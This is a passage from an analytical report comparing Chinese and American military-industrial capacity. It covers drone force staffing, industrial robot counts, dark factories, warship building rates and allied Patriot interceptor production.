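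Urbanski's demographic argument also covers Germany and China. Germany has passed a law preparing for a possible return to conscription. China expects to lose at least a quarter of its workforce by 2050, but it would still have more than a billion people. Its army would have to pay higher wages and compete harder for young workers, but it would not face an absolute shortage of people.

Unmanned units can also recruit people the infantry cannot. Brovdi's branch plans to grow from 15,000 to 30,000 people and is seeking civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers absent from other units, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia*. Training a drone pilot takes one to two months, though ground robots are harder to operate.

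### Whether people would still limit the size of the force

Brovdi's branch claims 35 percent of verified Russian casualties with 2 percent of Ukraine's military personnel. This comparison overstates how much drones multiply a small force, because cameras make their hits easier to verify and because other soldiers hold the line and make the enemy expose itself. If the branch's 15,000 people are 2 percent of the military, the 80,000 in drone operations are about 11 percent. General Andriy Biletsky, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, thinks ground robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026 and perhaps 80 percent later, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. His estimate covers infantry and leaves out the people who support the robots.

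RAND doubts that remotely operated robots reduce total personnel by much, and RUSI's guest commentary calls humans the bottleneck. A simple ratio shows when they would be right:

people per robot on duty = crews per post × (1 / robots per operator + support staff per robot)

A Ukrainian drone crew has 15 to 20 combat days a month, according to Militarnyi's *“10 Russians per month” Proposed as New Standard*, so keeping a post staffed every day takes 1.5 to 2 crews. The table assumes two crews and a force of 30,000 people.

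| Robots per operator | Support staff per robot | People per robot on duty | Robots on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 6,800 |
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 7,500 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 | 12,500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 21,400 |

One pilot in a Ukrainian unit already controls five bombers, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, and in one demonstration a single operator controlled more than 200 drones. But if each robot still needed two support staff, going from one robot per operator to 200 would let the same number of people field only about 50% more robots. Robots that repair, load and recharge other robots would therefore enlarge the force more than better autopilots would.

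Factories also limit the number of robots in service, to daily output multiplied by the number of days a robot lasts. The planned 25,000 robots in six months would be about 138 a day. At that rate, the force in the first row would have enough robots for all its people only if each robot lasted at least 36 days. If heavier fighting destroyed robots sooner, the force would run short of them and could use more factories. If robots lasted longer, the extra ones would sit in storage until the army found more people or needed fewer people per robot.

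## Industrial robots and automated factories in China and the United States

An army of machines would still depend on its country's population if building the machines took millions of workers. The best public guide to how much factory work machines already do is the annual robot count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents robot makers, national associations and research institutes. IFR (2026) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". Most are jointed arms that weld, lift or assemble. The definition excludes machine tools, conveyors and driverless carts, so the count leaves out much of the automation in a modern plant.

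### How many robots each country has

Factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, as Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. China installed 354,000 of them (59 percent), a fifth more than in 2024. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the United States second with almost 38,500, up 12 percent, and Japan third with 36,219, down 19 percent.

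Robots work for years, so the number in use is a better measure of capacity than one year's purchases. IFR (2025) counted 2,027,200 robots in Chinese factories in 2024 and 393,700 in American ones, a ratio of about five to one. China's stock doubled within three years, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). In 2025, China installed nearly as many robots as the United States had in use.

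Chinese firms made 195,000 of the robots that China installed in 2025. Their share of the Chinese market fell from 57 to 55 percent because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster. Chinese firms still sold about five times as many robots at home as all suppliers sold in the United States. If foreign suppliers pulled out, China could keep automating, though more slowly, provided its own robot makers did not depend on imported parts.

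The gap is widest in some of the industries closest to arms production. American carmakers installed 13,500 robots in 2025, and American electronics and metalworking firms installed about 3,000 each, according to preliminary figures in The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026). Chinese carmakers installed 78,900, about six times as many, while Chinese electronics firms installed 96,400 and metal and machinery firms 78,700, about 32 and 26 times the American numbers. The gaps in electronics and metalworking matter more for weapons than the gap in carmaking, because plants in those industries can make airframes, housings and circuit boards. But one year's figures may not be typical. Chinese textile firms bought 92 percent fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024, and food firms bought 37 percent fewer after buying 86 percent more in 2024.

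The IFR credits China's lead to a national robotics strategy. Its 2025 release dated the strategy to December 2021, but China's stock had already passed one million robots that year. Its 2026 releases put the start about ten years earlier, which fits the growth better. The American trade group A3 now wants a similar strategy, with a federal robotics office, tax incentives and a requirement that the government buy American robots. A3's members would profit from all three. The timing of China's growth also does not prove that the strategy caused it.

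### Why China ranks low in robots per worker

Robot density measures how many robots a country uses relative to its factory workforce:

robot density = robots in use / manufacturing employees × 10,000

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Density, 2024 data | Density, 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 166 | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | 307 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 446 | 452 |
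| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 449 | 469 |

In the 2024 data China ranked 22nd in the world in robot density. A year earlier, IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* had ranked it third, with a density of 470. China's ranking fell because IFR, which had divided the country's robots among about 37 million workers, adopted new workforce figures from China's National Bureau of Statistics, as Demaitre (2026) explains in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*. Dividing the 2024 stock of robots by the new density gives a workforce of about 122 million, more than three times the earlier figure. If the new figure is right, the old one left out most Chinese factory workers.

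The same calculation gives about 12.8 million factory workers for the United States. China therefore had about five times as many robots as the United States and nearly ten times as many factory workers. It had one robot for every 60 factory workers, while the United States had one for every 33 and South Korea one for every eight.

IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) moved China up to 19th, with a density of 193. China's density rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to IFR's *Roboterdichte*, a German version of the same release. If China and the United States both kept up the last year's pace, China would overtake the United States in about five years. That projection is uncertain, because IFR may have changed its data again. South Korea's density fell by an eighth in a year when its factories added 30,000 robots, which looks more like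 a revision than a real decline.

A small producer can have a high robot density. Singapore ranks second, with 873, because it has few factory workers. The volume of weapons a country could make depends more on its total number of robots and on the people and machines that work beside them. Density is a better guide to whether population still limits output, and on that question China's figure counts against the factory claim. Even if each Chinese robot did the work of five people, two million robots would do the work of ten million, in an industry that employs about 122 million. People still do most of the work in Chinese manufacturing, and in American manufacturing too.

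### What a "dark factory" does

A few plants are far more automated than the national averages. In an automated factory, machines do most of the handling, assembly and inspection. Companies call a factory that runs almost without people a dark factory, because robots do not need the lights on.

The best-known example is Xiaomi's smartphone plant in Changping, Beijing, which opened in July 2024. It cost about 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) and has 11 production lines, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. Xiaomi claims that 81 percent of the production line is automated. People still supervise and maintain the machines.

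Some press coverage has exaggerated Xiaomi's claims about its phone factory. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes a plant with no human workers on site that makes ten million phones a year, or one a second. SlashGear points out that ten million a year is one every 3.15 seconds. According to Business Today's *So much to learn from China!*, ten million is the plant's maximum capacity, so it is not evidence of how many phones Xiaomi actually makes there.

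An automation rate is also a poor substitute for a headcount. Suppose that 81 percent means that machines do 81 percent of the labour that each phone would need on a manual line. Then output per worker would rise by a simple formula, where a is the share that machines have taken over:

output per worker, compared with a manual line = 1 / (1 − a)

At 81 percent automation, each worker would produce about five times as much as on a manual line. At 95 percent it would be 20 times, and at 99 percent 100 times. Automating the last few jobs therefore raises output per worker far more than automating the first 81 percent. The formula overstates the plant's output per worker because it leaves out the technicians and engineers that the robots require.

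Xiaomi also says its software now adjusts assembly settings by itself and has cut the time to fix a fault from two hours to three minutes, according to the Russian report *Xiaomi показала завод будущего, который учится и становится умнее* (Jin, 2026). If a line broke down once a day, the faster repairs would raise its output by about 9 percent. The software would also help an arms plant, but only with faults it can diagnose or correct, which would not include the robot fires at the Mesquite shell plant.

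*Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (闫, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes an "unmanned" line at a Guangzhou plant run by the appliance maker TCL that produces an air conditioner every seven seconds. If it never stopped, the line would make about 4.5 million a year. "Unmanned" refers only to the line, so it does not show how many people work in the rest of the complex.

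The most relevant example for weapons is a metalworking plant. 人民網's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), from the Japanese edition of the Communist Party newspaper's website, describes a visit at ten in the evening. Driverless carts carried parts to more than ten large machining centres, which cut metal with hardly anyone in sight. Machining suits night work because a single cut can take a long time and the machine can run unattended. One evening visit does not show how many people prepare tools, load the carts or check parts during the day. Still, this kind of automation is plausible and would carry over to metal parts for weapons. IFR's robot count would exclude most of it, since neither the carts nor the machining centres are industrial robots.

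Chinese companies also use their factories as advertising. Xiaomi has let visitors into its Beijing car plant since November 2024, and tickets can be harder to get than concert seats, according to *New assembly lines are becoming China's unlikeliest tourist draws* (闫, 2026). A company that sells tours of its robots has a reason not to mention the workers who remain.

### Robots in arms plants

A much-repeated claim about Chinese arms plants comes from a 2018 South China Morning Post interview with Xu Zhigang, the lead scientist of a state programme for automating weapons production. Xu said that a third of China's ammunition factories had begun to replace workers with "smart machines". He expected all of them to do so within ten years and output to rise by 100 to 200 percent. IBTimes UK's *China's AI-powered ammunitions robot force to help triple production of next-gen bombs*, which relays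 the interview, reports that one bomb assembly line had gone from more than 100 workers to three.

Xu had an interest in the programme's reputation, and a factory that has "begun" to replace workers may have bought only one machine. The figure for the assembly line is more specific. If the line's output stayed the same, each remaining worker would produce more than 33 times as much as before. The saving seems credible for a plant that assembles a standard bomb, because managers have a strong reason to keep people away from explosives, but the figure covers only assembly.

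The forecast is also less dramatic than the headline, since growth of 100 to 200 percent over ten years is 7 to 12 percent a year. Even the disappointing American shell programme raised output by about 27 percent a year. If Xu was right, robots would let China steadily increase ammunition output with far fewer people at risk, but he did not describe a wartime surge.

Xu's figures cover only ammunition, so they do not show how much China has automated its aircraft and missile plants. IFR's figures do not show this either, because they count the robots bought by metal and machinery firms without separating arms makers from firms that make pumps or lifts.

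The failure of the automated American shell plant at Mesquite is much better documented. Xiaomi could test its phone line against products it already knew how to make, while General Dynamics had to get an unproven process and new robots working at the same time. The comparison suggests that automation brings benefits soonest when a factory already makes the product well without it.

### Humanoid robots

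Humanoid robots might eventually do work that fixed robot arms cannot, such as fetching parts, fitting cables and clearing up after a fault. Urbanski reports in a RUSI commentary that Chinese firms took close to 90 percent of the world market for humanoids in 2025. The two leaders, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. Western makers pay nearly three times as much for parts.

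A 90 percent share of the humanoid market is not yet a large industrial advantage, because the market is small. Sales of 10,000 humanoids would equal about 3 percent of the industrial robots that China installed that year, and buyers may want them for research or display. Humanoids have to match ordinary automation on working speed, energy use and maintenance costs to compete with it, according to World of Industries' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, which reproduces an IFR text.

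China's two million industrial robots cannot serve as the reserve army of civilian robots that RethinkX envisions, because most are robotic arms fixed to a factory floor, and its humanoids number only in the thousands. Urbanski expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and haul supplies, and the ones that fight to be four-legged machines, aircraft and boats rather than humanoids.

### Magnets and other parts

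The lead in humanoids matters more as a sign of who makes cheap parts than for the humanoids themselves. Urbanski notes that different kinds of robots may use the same actuators (the motor units that move a robot's joints), batteries and sensors. Actuators, like drone motors, need permanent magnets, nearly all of which come from China.

Since 2025, China has tightened export controls on rare earths, the metals in the strongest magnets. Delayed shipments nearly stopped production lines at German car suppliers, and Tesla had to halt production of its Optimus humanoid. Urbanski adds that more than 80,000 components in some 1,900 American weapons systems depend directly on minerals that Beijing controls. That figure doesn't show how much production would stop if China cut off exports, since manufacturers may have stocks or substitutes for some components. It also includes minerals that aren't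 used in magnets.

A magnet embargo would make it harder for the United States to build both drones and the robots it would need to produce them faster. American factories could keep using the robots they already own, so the main effect would be to stop the country from expanding production. The obvious precaution is to stockpile magnets, which keep much better than rocket motors or seekers and take up little space. A stockpile would allow time to build magnet plants outside China, though the government would have to decide in advance how many drones and robots it might need.

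### From civilian robots to weapons

Urbanski argues that China could turn its lead in robots into weapons because civilian and military machines share components, the same firms can make both, and the state already has a system for bringing companies such as Unitree into army supply. At an arms fair in Riyadh in February 2026, a state-linked Chinese firm showed a robot dog carrying four anti-tank missiles and described it as ready for production. The display shows that a Chinese firm has fitted existing weapons to a type of robot that civilian companies also sell, though not that the firm has delivered any armed robots.

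Some of China's industrial robots would be easier to switch to arms production than others. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery took 72 percent of the robots that China installed in 2025, and the other 100,000 went to other industries. To make a new product, a robot arm needs a new program, a new gripper, new fixtures to hold the part, and a new inspection routine. Robots in food or textile plants would contribute little to arms production. Those in electronics plants could probably switch to drone circuit boards and cameras within months, since the products are similar.

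Robots would do less to shorten military testing or to supply explosives and propellant. China's lead in robots is therefore a much stronger reason to expect large numbers of small drones than large numbers of missiles.

American software might offset part of China's lead. Urbanski thinks China is ahead overall but accepts that the United States leads in software for autonomous machines, partly through Waymo and Tesla. Better software could reduce the number of operators each drone needs and help it find a target despite jamming. He thinks the American lead is shrinking and cites Stanford's AI Index, which found the gap between American and Chinese AI models essentially closed. Later scores suggest a gap remains. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its own model, the highest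 score among models that anyone can download. These scores mostly reflect work with text and code, so they are weak evidence of which country writes better drone software.

Software is also easier to copy than a factory. Urbanski says Chinese developers train their models on answers from American ones, which gives them similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. He also suggests China could get combat data from Russia, which needs Chinese components. If China obtained better guidance software either way, it could install it on every compatible drone its factories made. An American firm with better software would still have to find motors and magnets for its drones.

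## Shipbuilding in China and the United States

China's industrial lead over the United States looks largest in shipbuilding. Chinese yards built more than half of the world's merchant tonnage in 2025, and American yards built almost none. According to a much-quoted US Navy slide, China's shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times America's. But a large warship takes years to build, so most of that capacity would matter only in a long war.

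### Merchant tonnage and warships

The world's shipyards completed 72.3 million gross tons of merchant ships in 2025. China built 52.6 percent of this, South Korea 27.6 percent and Japan 14.0 percent, according to the Japan Ship Exporters' Association's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*. The American share was 0.11 percent in 2024 and effectively zero in 2025, the CSIS analyst Funaiole told Congress in *Charting a New Course* (2026).

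China's lead is still growing. Its yards took 81.8 percent of new orders in the first nine months of 2026, according to Chinese ministry figures in PortNews' *China takes 81.8% of global new ship orders as output jumps 50.7%* (2026). The ministry measures deadweight, the load a ship can carry, which gives more weight to the tankers and bulk carriers that China builds in large numbers. China's share of orders in the year to September was 74 percent when adjusted for the work needed to build each type of ship, according to MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026).

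The two navies are much closer in size. The fleet totals below come from *Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025), and the submarine figures are IISS counts from CNN, via Deccan Herald.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warships and large support ships in service, 2022 | 351 | 294 |
| Nuclear submarines in service, early 2025 | 12 | 65 |
| Nuclear submarines launched, 2016–2020 | 3 (23,000 tons) | 7 (55,500 tons) |
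| Nuclear submarines launched, 2021–2025 | 10 (79,000 tons) | 7 (55,500 tons) |

American ships are larger on average, and the American fleet still weighs more in total, at over 4 million tonnes according to PierNext, a website of the Port of Barcelona. China's ships are newer, with about 70 percent launched after 2010, compared with about 25 percent of American ones, according to CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*. The American lead in firepower has shrunk. In 2004 the US Navy had more than 200 times as many vertical launch cells (tubes for firing missiles) as China's navy, and by 2023 it had about twice as many, according to the trade site Defence Industry Europe.

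### The claim that China has 200 times the capacity

A slide by the Office of Naval Intelligence that circulated online in 2023 puts the capacity of Chinese shipyards at about 23.25 million gross tons a year and that of American yards at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232. Trevithick's *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* reports that the Navy confirmed the slide was genuine. The Navy said its analysts had used public sources, including commercial shipbuilding data, and had not meant the slide as a thorough study of China's commercial industry.

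Gross tonnage is based on a ship's internal volume, so a container ship counts for far more than a destroyer, though the destroyer takes much more work per ton. The American figure is also so small that one large ship can change the ratio greatly. The 30 ships that Swiss buyers received from Chinese warship yards between 2019 and 2024 averaged about 137,000 gross tons. If American yards built one more ship of that size each year, the ratio would fall from 232 to about 98, but the US Navy would be no stronger.

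Displacement, the weight of water that a hull pushes aside, is a better measure for warships. Funaiole and colleagues count at least 39 warships launched by four Chinese shipbuilding centres between 2019 and 2023, with a total displacement of more than 550,000 tons. That is about 110,000 tons a year, and nuclear submarines from another yard add roughly 16,000. In *Challenges Facing the Navy’s and Coast Guard’s Shipbuilding Programs*, a CBO statement to Congress, Labs (2026) estimates that American yards were building 78,000 tons of combat ships a year in 2024. He spreads each ship's weight evenly over its construction, so a 7,600-ton destroyer that takes seven years to build counts as 1,086 tons a year.

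On these figures, China builds about 1.6 times as much warship tonnage as the United States. The comparison is rough because Labs leaves out fuel and ammunition, which probably makes the American ships look lighter than the Chinese ones, and the Chinese total omits warships from some smaller yards. Even so, the real gap in warship building is much closer to two to one than to 200 to one. The slide is more useful as a measure of latent military power, but it has the same weakness as the billion-drone estimate, which is the assumption that civilian capacity can easily switch to weapons.

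### How Chinese yards mix merchant and naval work

The state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) builds most of China's warships and is the world's largest commercial shipbuilder. It controls 35 of the 307 Chinese yards that Funaiole and colleagues studied, and those 35 built about 40 percent of the country's merchant tonnage. Twelve of the 35 build warships, and in the largest of these, warships and merchant ships share docks and steel supplies.

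Building merchant ships and warships in the same yards gives the Chinese navy a steadier industry. CSIS's *Murky Waters* explains that merchant orders keep shared production lines busy in peacetime and help pay for cranes and docks that the navy also uses. When merchant orders collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, naval contracts kept Chinese yards working, so they could keep skilled workers and suppliers while foreign competitors shrank or closed. By one estimate, a single aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as ten supertankers.

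Foreign customers help sustain this system. They took about three-quarters of the merchant tonnage from CSSC's yards between 2019 and 2024. Evergreen, a Taiwanese shipping line, bought many of its newest ships from yards that also build vessels China could use to invade Taiwan.

Shipyards can also move commercial ships out of a dock to make room for warships. Workers had to move a container ship out of a dry dock before they could assemble China's third carrier, the *Fujian*, there, according to CSIS's *The Threat of China’s Shipbuilding Empire*. According to the U.S. Navy's slide, China has more than 50 docks that could physically hold a carrier.

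But few of those docks are likely to be empty. In September 2026 Chinese yards had orders equal to 4.2 years of work at their recent peak output. Hudong-Zhonghua, which builds both warships and gas carriers, was offering its latest delivery slots for gas carriers in 2031. In a war the government could push merchant work aside, and many foreign buyers would probably cancel anyway. But yards would first have to finish the half-built hulls or float them out, and they would also need radars, sonars and missile launchers for the new warships. Funaiole concedes that warships and merchant ships differ so much in design and construction that building both can make a yard less efficient.

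Concentration also makes China's shipyards vulnerable to attack. CSSC has spent billions of dollars moving several yards onto large sites such as Changxing Island, near Shanghai. This makes it easier to share workers and equipment, but an enemy would know where to strike, and a shipyard cannot disperse into small workshops as Ukraine's drone makers did.

### Why American warships take nine or ten years

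American yards took five to six years to build a destroyer or submarine in the 2000s and now take nine to ten. The delays grew slightly in the past year despite large investments. Labs estimates that if yards still built at the old speed, the fleet would have an average of 20 more ships between 2026 and 2030, mostly destroyers and submarines.

Labs thinks labour problems are probably the largest cause in recent years. Nearly all the major yards struggle to hire and keep workers, and many of their most experienced people have retired or soon will. Suppliers are scarce too, as they are for missiles. About 70 percent of the firms that make critical submarine parts have no competitor.

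The Virginia-class attack submarine is a long-established design, but its boats are an average of four years late. The Navy bought two a year for most of the past decade, while shipyards have built only 1.1 a year in the past two years, so the backlog has grown by almost one boat a year.

The Constellation-class frigate suffered more from changes to its design. Congress authorised the first ship in 2020, and the Navy expected it to enter service in 2026. The ship grew from 7,300 tons to more than 7,800 while the Navy was still refining the design, and it will now arrive no earlier than 2029. In late 2025 the Navy cancelled four of the six frigates it had ordered. It plans to replace the class with a smaller ship, based on an existing Coast Guard vessel, that more yards should be able to build.

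Money no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Labs argues that the Navy and its shipbuilders have had the resources in recent years but have still failed to deliver ships on time. The Navy requested $65.8 billion for shipbuilding for fiscal year 2027, according to the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Shipbuilding Plan*, up from $47.4 billion the year before, according to Defense News' *Navy shipbuilding plan would cost $1 trillion over the next 30 years*.

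Some of the new money would add to the strain. The Navy wants nuclear-powered battleships, the first of which would cost about $23 billion, according to CBO's *The Navy's New Battleship Program* (2026). By 2035 the Navy's new plan would more than double the tonnage of large surface warships that yards must produce. In a sign of improvement, fewer than 10 percent of workers now resign each year at Bath Iron Works, which builds destroyers, and at Electric Boat, which builds submarines. It will take years to see whether that shortens construction.

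### Repairs come before new ships

The United States fought in the Second World War for less than four years. At today's pace, a destroyer ordered on the first day of a war that long would arrive about five years after the fighting ended, or one or two years after at the pace of the 2000s. The Navy would have to fight with ships already in service or under construction. Armed Forces Press' *the numbers don't spin...and happy New Year to all* (2025) expected the Navy to commission two destroyers in 2026. At that rate, replacing ten destroyers lost in the first weeks of a war would take five years.

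China could replace its losses faster than the United States, but not fast enough for a short war. Its four main shipbuilding centres launched about eight warships a year between 2019 and 2023, so replacing 24 lost warships would take about three years unless they used merchant docks for naval work. In the meantime, China's merchant fleet could carry troops, fuel and supplies.

Repairing ships can add to the available fleet much sooner than building new ones. By Labs's count, the US Navy has 48 attack submarines, a third of which are undergoing or awaiting maintenance. If the Navy cut that share to its target of 20 percent, it could deploy about six more submarines, which would take more than five years to build at the current rate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Navy Readiness* that the Navy lost more than 15,000 submarine operating days to maintenance delays and idle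 time over ten years, equivalent to keeping four submarines out of service for the whole decade.

A shortage of dock space causes part of the backlog. Retired submarines wait at piers, with their crews, for a dry dock where workers can remove the reactor fuel. The public yards finish only about 11 percent of major submarine overhauls on time, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO Critical of US Navy Saying Submarines Are Idle*. The yards also need repairs that will take more decades, Williams (2026) reports in *The Navy’s public shipyards will take more decades to repair, GAO says*. A navy at war could leave the retired boats where they were, but damaged ships would still compete with submarines for docks. The GAO warned in 2021 that the Navy had not had to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since the Second World War. Allied yards could take some of the work if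 they were out of range of Chinese missiles.

American shipbuilding was much faster in the Second World War than it is today, but the wartime buildup began before the country was fighting. Congress approved a huge expansion of the fleet in July 1940, 17 months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Workers began building the carrier *Essex* in April 1941, and the Navy commissioned it 20 months later, whereas today's Ford-class carriers take ten to eleven years. Most of the large carriers that fought in 1944 were ordered in 1940.

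In 1942, therefore, the Navy depended on prewar ships and on repairing them. After bombs damaged the carrier *Yorktown* in the Coral Sea that May, workers at Pearl Harbor patched it up in about three days, in time for the Battle of Midway. Freymann and Halem (2025) note in *The Arsenal of Democracy* that Japanese leaders had expected America to need years to mobilise. New American carriers did not arrive in large numbers until late 1943, but by then Japan had lost four of its own at Midway and could not replace them as quickly.

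Merchant ships were simpler to build. American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels of a standard design. The first took about eight months, and later ones averaged around six weeks. China's merchant yards would be best suited to a wartime programme like this, building transports and simple support ships. It is much less clear that they could build destroyers that way.

### Robots in the yards and ships without crews

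Because labour is the main bottleneck in American shipbuilding, robots could help. Yards in China, South Korea and the United States already use machines to weld flat steel panels, whose seams are long and straight. Fitting pipes and cables inside a finished hull is harder to automate, because the spaces are cramped and the work differs between compartments.

To raise submarine output from 1.1 to 2 a year with the same workforce, yards would have to cut the labour in each boat by 45 percent, even if labour were the only limit. If welding took a fifth of the hours and robots did all of it, output would rise only to about 1.4 a year. Changes in design could achieve more. Navy leaders told the CBO that they want ships that take fewer hours to build, with enough room for straight pipes, for example. Such ships would also be easier for robots to work on. Robots might fit best in the plants of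 the more than 20 companies that now build parts of submarines for the two main yards, since those plants can repeat the same section without occupying a dock.

Ordinary boatyards can build small crewless vessels, which need no cabins, so production would not depend on the large yards. Ukraine, which had almost no navy left, has sunk several Russian warships in the Black Sea with explosive boats steered from shore. These boats are the closest equivalent at sea to the cheap drones for which factory output matters most. But American boats would have to cross thousands of kilometres of ocean to reach Taiwan or travel there on larger, crewed ships.

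Larger crewless ships could carry missiles farther, but they would not solve the shortage of missiles. Each of the US Navy's ageing Ticonderoga-class cruisers has 122 launch cells, so the Navy would need 31 crewless ships with four cells each to carry as many missiles as one cruiser. Thirty-one ships would be harder to destroy than one, but the fleet would have no more missiles to fire and would still need another ship or aircraft to find the targets.

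China is also building crewless vessels. Satellite images in *Ship Wars* show one at a CSSC site that also builds merchant ships. If such vessels took over much of the fighting at sea, the skills and docks that limit how fast destroyers can be built would matter less, and China's larger shipbuilding workforce and its lead in motors and batteries would matter more.

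## Sharing arms production among allies

American yards build almost no merchant ships, but South Korea and Japan together built about 42 percent of the world's merchant tonnage in 2025, against China's 53 percent. Adding allies therefore closes most of a gap that the United States looks unable to close alone. *Underestimating China* (Campbell and Doshi, 2025) makes this argument for military, economic and technological power as a whole. Campbell and Doshi, who both worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, call the pooled capacity of the United States and its partners "allied scale".

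Doshi's *Balancing a Bigger China* compares China with a group made up of the United States, the European Union and nine other partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Taiwan. The group has more than twice China's GDP after adjusting for prices, spends more than twice as much on defence, and does about half of the world's manufacturing, compared with China's third.

Doshi conceded in a 2026 speech that this advantage is "entirely theoretical", according to *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. The total includes Taiwan, whose factories could be under attack, and India, which has no alliance with the United States and buys many of its weapons from Russia. Each government would also keep part of its output for its own forces. Allied factories also often depend on the same supplier, so a second production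 line may only compete with the first for parts.

### Patriot interceptors in Japan

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries has built PAC-3 interceptors, the newer type of Patriot missile, under licence from Lockheed Martin since 2008. Reuters' *Exclusive-US-Japan Patriot missile production plan hits Boeing component roadblock* (July 2024) reported that Mitsubishi was making about 30 a year and could make about 60, but only if Boeing supplied more seekers. Going beyond 60 would have required a new plant, and Mitsubishi or the United States would have had to pay for it because Japan's subsidies covered only equipment for its own forces.

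Boeing raised its seeker deliveries by more than 30 percent in 2025, but Euromaidan Press' *Japan builds the missiles Ukraine needs most* still put Mitsubishi's output at roughly 30 missiles a year in July 2026. If that figure is current, the extra seekers went to Lockheed's own production line.

Export rules also delayed Japan's help. Until December 2023, Japanese firms that made weapons under licence could export only parts to the licensing country, according to The Asia Business Daily. Japan then allowed exports of finished missiles, signed a contract in July 2024 and completed delivery by November 2025, according to The Japan Times (2025). Stars and Stripes (2024) put the sale at about $19.6 million, enough for about five missiles at $4 million each. The Defense Post's *Japan Delivers First Domestically Produced Patriot Interceptors to US* cites an estimate of about ten, which suggests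 a cheaper version. At the rate American forces fired Patriots in the first campaign against Iran, ten would have lasted about seven hours. The missiles came from the Japanese air force's stockpile, so the sale did not show that Japan could build more.

Japan loosened its arms export rules again in April 2026 and now allows exports of lethal weapons to 17 partner countries. It still bars selling them to countries at war, except in narrow circumstances, so Ukraine cannot buy weapons from Mitsubishi.

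The United States also depends on its allies. It lost the ability to make the gyroscopes that guide the older PAC-2 missile, leaving Japan as the only producer, and had to ask Tokyo for supplies in 2014.

### Patriot interceptors in Germany

Germany is setting up production of the GEM-T, a modernised PAC-2 Patriot missile that explodes near its target. The Patriot maker Raytheon and the German arm of the European missile firm MBDA jointly own the company that will assemble it at Schrobenhausen in Bavaria. Raytheon keeps the design rights and supplies components, according to IO+'s *European Patriot plant to begin production in 2027* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Niemcy szykują się na produkcję pocisków do Patriotów*, citing the German press, reports that experience in Ukraine suggests it takes more than one PAC-2 to stop a ballistic missile.

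The firms proposed the line at the end of 2022, and NATO's procurement agency ordered up to 1,000 missiles in January 2024. The first deliveries are due in 2027. Інше ТВ's *Обіцяні Україні ракети GEM-T до Patriot будуть виготовлені...через 2 роки* (2026) gives the planned capacity as 180 missiles a year and estimates that a later order for Ukraine brings total orders to about 1,700. Building that many would take the line more than nine years at full capacity, though Raytheon plans to build only part of Ukraine's order in Germany.

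The project should still add more than Japan's line has so far. According to Infokava's *Germany to start making Patriot missiles for Ukraine*, Bayern-Chemie will make the rocket motors in Bavaria. This adds another source for a part that often holds up production. The remaining weak point is the supply of American components. Portal Obronny's *Niemcy wzmacniają obronę powietrzną. Inwestycja w system Patriot za 4 mld euro* notes that a planned German purchase of at least 480 missiles, for delivery in 2030–2033, depends on those components arriving on time.

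Production of the PAC-3 in Germany is much less certain. *Germany, US to expand shared production of Patriot interceptors, strike missiles* (Sprenger, 2026) reported a September agreement to make Germany an additional production hub for scarce American weapons. But German officials were still pressing for the PAC-3, and Lockheed had shown little interest in licensing it to European firms, according to The Straits Times' *Germany, US ink deal to deepen defence cooperation between industries*. A month later, *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe* (Sprenger, 2026) quoted a Lockheed executive as saying that the company was weighing European partners and that any production in Germany would probably involve a firm like Diehl.

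### When a second factory adds weapons

The rule that the slowest stage limits shell production also applies to missiles that several countries build together:

missiles per year = the smallest of (seekers, rocket motors, home assembly + foreign assembly)

According to Cancian and Park, Lockheed could already assemble 2,000 PAC-3 interceptors a year by running more shifts. Boeing plans to triple its seeker capacity over seven years to match that goal, keeping the work in Huntsville, Alabama, according to Defense News' *Pentagon, Boeing agree to triple PAC-3 seeker production* (2026). A foreign assembly line would therefore add missiles only if seeker output passed 2,000 a year or Lockheed could not hire enough workers for the extra shifts. A second seeker plant in Japan or Germany would help much more than a second assembly line.

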